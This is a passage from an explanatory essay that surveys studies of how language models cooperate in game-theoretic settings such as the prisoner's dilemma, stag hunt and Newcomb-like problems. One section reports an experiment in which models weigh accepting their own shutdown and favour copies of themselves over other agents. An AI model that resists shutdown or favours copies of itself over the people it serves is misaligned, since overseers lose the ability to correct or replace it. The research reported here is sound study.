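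The weakness of the definition is that some games have no equilibrium at intermediate values of s. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two sellers each choose a price of $2, $3, $4 or $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns that price minus $2. Suppose s is 0.45. If both charge $2, a seller who considers charging $5 expects 0.45 × $5 + 0.55 × $0 = $2.25, so she raises her price. But if both charge $5, a seller who considers $4 expects 0.45 × $4 + 0.55 × $6 = $5.10, so she undercuts. Undercutting is also profitable at $4 and $3, and randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either. Kundu and colleagues give another game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, that has no equilibrium for any s strictly between 0 and 1. In such cases, players would get no recommendation from the definition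 even if they knew exactly how similar they were.

They tested Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma on four games besides the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | What the definition implies | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: three players each keep 1 point, or contribute it to be multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally | Everyone contributes if s is above 1/2 | Gemini contributed at high rates from 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, and Claude never contributed |
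| Traveller's dilemma | Both charge $5 if s is above 2/3 | Gemini behaved much as in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemma cooperated only at 100%, and DeepSeek mostly defected there |
| Stag hunt: hunting a stag pays 5 each if both do it and nothing if only one does, while a hare always pays 3 | Both hunting the stag is always an equilibrium, and the only one if s is above 3/5 | Most hunted the stag without a score, and low scores put them off |
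| Chicken | The chance of going straight falls from 10% to 0 as s rises from 0 to 1 | Most scores made them swerve more often, but Gemma went straight at 0% |

In the public goods game, the definition sets the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma, yet most of the models cooperated far less. This may be because both other players were unlikely to follow them, although each extra contribution is worth the same whether or not the third player contributes. In Chicken, Gemma took a score of 0% to mean that the other driver would do the opposite, so going straight seemed safe.

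The wording also affected whether models cooperated. When the prompt stated the difference instead of the similarity ("30% different" rather than "70% similar"), Claude defected at every level and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when they were told only that someone had computed a score, but not what it was. The definition describes the most consistent models fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't explain these effects.

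### Where the score comes from

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma, this time naming a test that the score supposedly came from. Seven were published tests on subjects such as expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality and career interests. One of these tests asks how much the model would like to drive a bus. The researchers also included a test of behaviour in the similarity game itself, as well as random coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process generated and assigned to each agent.

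The source barely affected cooperation, even though the prompt urged models to think hard about how important the test was. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the random sequences were irrelevant, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the coin tosses or die rolls matched perfectly.

Matching coin tosses are not evidence about how two agents make decisions, so the score gives neither an EDT agent nor an LDT agent a reason to raise her C. A model could still argue that other models will be misled by the score in the same way it is. But then the correlation would come from their shared way of thinking, and the model would need other evidence for it. Kundu and colleagues worry that a score of this sort may work "merely as a persuasive label".

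They then computed real similarity scores for five models on four of the tests, using 150 questions from each. One set of scores came from comparing the models' answers, in most cases by counting how often two models agreed. For the other set, they showed each model another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked it to estimate how similar the two were. Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions on which the models often gave different answers but still rated each other as highly similar. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on the test or the model being judged. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde concludes that agents tend to overestimate their similarity.

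Given similarity scores based on their measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, the models defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. Given scores based on their own ratings, they averaged 1.62. On the moral dilemmas, they averaged about 1.73 with either kind of score. So the models sometimes did better by overestimating their similarity, but only because their opponents did so too. A model that learned to discount an inflated score could exploit all the others.

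Measured agreement has its own problems as a guide to C. Two models can disagree about advanced mathematics and still reason identically about a simple game. Soares gives a similar example of two people who make the same move but draw different pictures. Models can also agree on nearly every moral question because the answers are obvious, and such agreement gives little information about C. One of the dilemmas, for example, asks whether a lifeguard should ignore someone struggling in the water.

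### Shared reasoning, shared identity and past play

A model might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does, or because the copy is the same model. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated these explanations using over 200,000 decisions by seven models. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their apparent loyalty to copies therefore seems to come from expecting the copies to reason as they do. Both EDT and LDT recommend basing cooperation on that expectation, since neither gives any weight to identity itself.

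Perrault and Wilder (2026) found less consistent results in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They put GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy where agents earn credits to pay for their own upkeep and shut down if they run out. A model chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and another agent. They told the model that the other agent was either its "continuation" or a "fork", and kept the descriptions otherwise identical. The continuation and the fork both shared the model's entire history, so the model's correlation with each should have been the same.

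GPT Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would get them. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the model put some value on the other agent's success for its own sake, and that how much depended on how close the label made the two agents seem. Claude Fable gave up credits for nearly every kind of agent, including ones with different weights and histories, so its generosity can't have depended much on correlation.

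In another version, the agents read that the simulation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits per model. This makes cooperating with copies a good strategy, but only Claude Fable responded by favouring copies of itself over other agents. GPT Sol and GLM became less cooperative and mostly maximised their own immediate credits.

These findings don't contradict the experiments by Za and colleagues, who tested different models in different games. But they show that cooperation between copies doesn't establish that a model is reasoning about correlation. In Christiano's terms, it might be acting from kindness. Perrault and Wilder propose telling the two apart by giving the players conflicting interests. An agent that cares about its copy should keep helping it, while one that helps only because they share goals should stop. Perrault and Wilder also caution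 that current models' behaviour varies greatly with the wording of the task.

Agents can also work out how similar they are without being given a score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, gave language models records of past play. According to Kundu and colleagues, the records showed either earlier games between the two agents or how each had played separately against the same computer-controlled characters. Agents that planned their moves ended up cooperating consistently in simple social dilemmas. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their earlier idea of an agent that predicts its own behaviour along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

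In their earlier theory, two identical agents could defect forever if they began with too little confidence that they were alike. The language models' success suggests that they started with more confidence, which would fit their high ratings of one another. A full record gives an agent more information than a score does, since it can show what the other player does after a defection as well as how often the two agree. The record is therefore a better basis for cooperation, but the extra information makes it harder to tell how much of the cooperation is due to similarity.

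### What models say about Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can also ask models directly which decisions they favour. In 2024, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Some have a correct answer, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. Others are about the model's own view, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy that chooses second without seeing the first move. Models that answered more of the first kind correctly also tended to favour EDT on the second kind. Anthropic later found the same pattern when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation between ability on these questions and rejecting CDT is about 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

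Nobody has established what causes the trend, so it doesn't show that better reasoners see that CDT is wrong. The models may have learned to reject CDT from online discussions, including those on LessWrong, where CDT has few defenders. Their answers also depend on the question's wording. Claude Fable, for instance, took both boxes by default but only one when prompted to ignore what most philosophers think.

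The questions are even less informative about LDT, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of them. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so Opus's disagreement with EDT isn't evidence that it preferred FDT. One of the 17 resembles a version of the smoking lesion in which both theories recommend smoking, and Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking. Ordinary EDT and FDT clearly give different answers to only three of the 17, and they differ on one of those only because the question mentions EDT by name.

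Cooper left out another 16 questions that don't cleanly measure a preference between theories. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to follow CDT. Opus always answered no, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think no warning is needed.

### From behaviour to rational choice

Kundu and colleagues offer similarity equilibrium as a description of how models decide, and doubt that they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would decide the same way. A causal decision theorist who regards the similarity scores as mere correlations will defect whatever the scores are. She can accept every experimental result and still think the cooperating models are mistaken. Their higher payoffs needn't change her mind, since she already grants that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer.

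The experiments can't decide between EDT and LDT either. A similarity score doesn't show whether the correlation runs through the agent's decision function, so both kinds of agent could respond to it in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers would need a correlation that an EDT agent takes into account and an LDT agent ignores, as in XOR Blackmail. Even then, they would learn only which theory a model's behaviour resembles, which doesn't establish that the theory is right.

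Researchers can run the same two models against each other many times and record how often each cooperates when the other does. This would give an EDT agent an estimate of C, but an LDT agent would still have to decide how much of it to count.

Designers can use a similarity score without settling any of this, because they are in the position of Oesterheld and colleagues' principals. If the score depends on how a company's model behaves, making the model less cooperative will lower the score and cause other models to defect against it. Even a company that follows CDT would then have a reason to build a model that cooperates with similar ones. If the score comes from coin tosses or is made up, the company could have its model defect and keep the same score.
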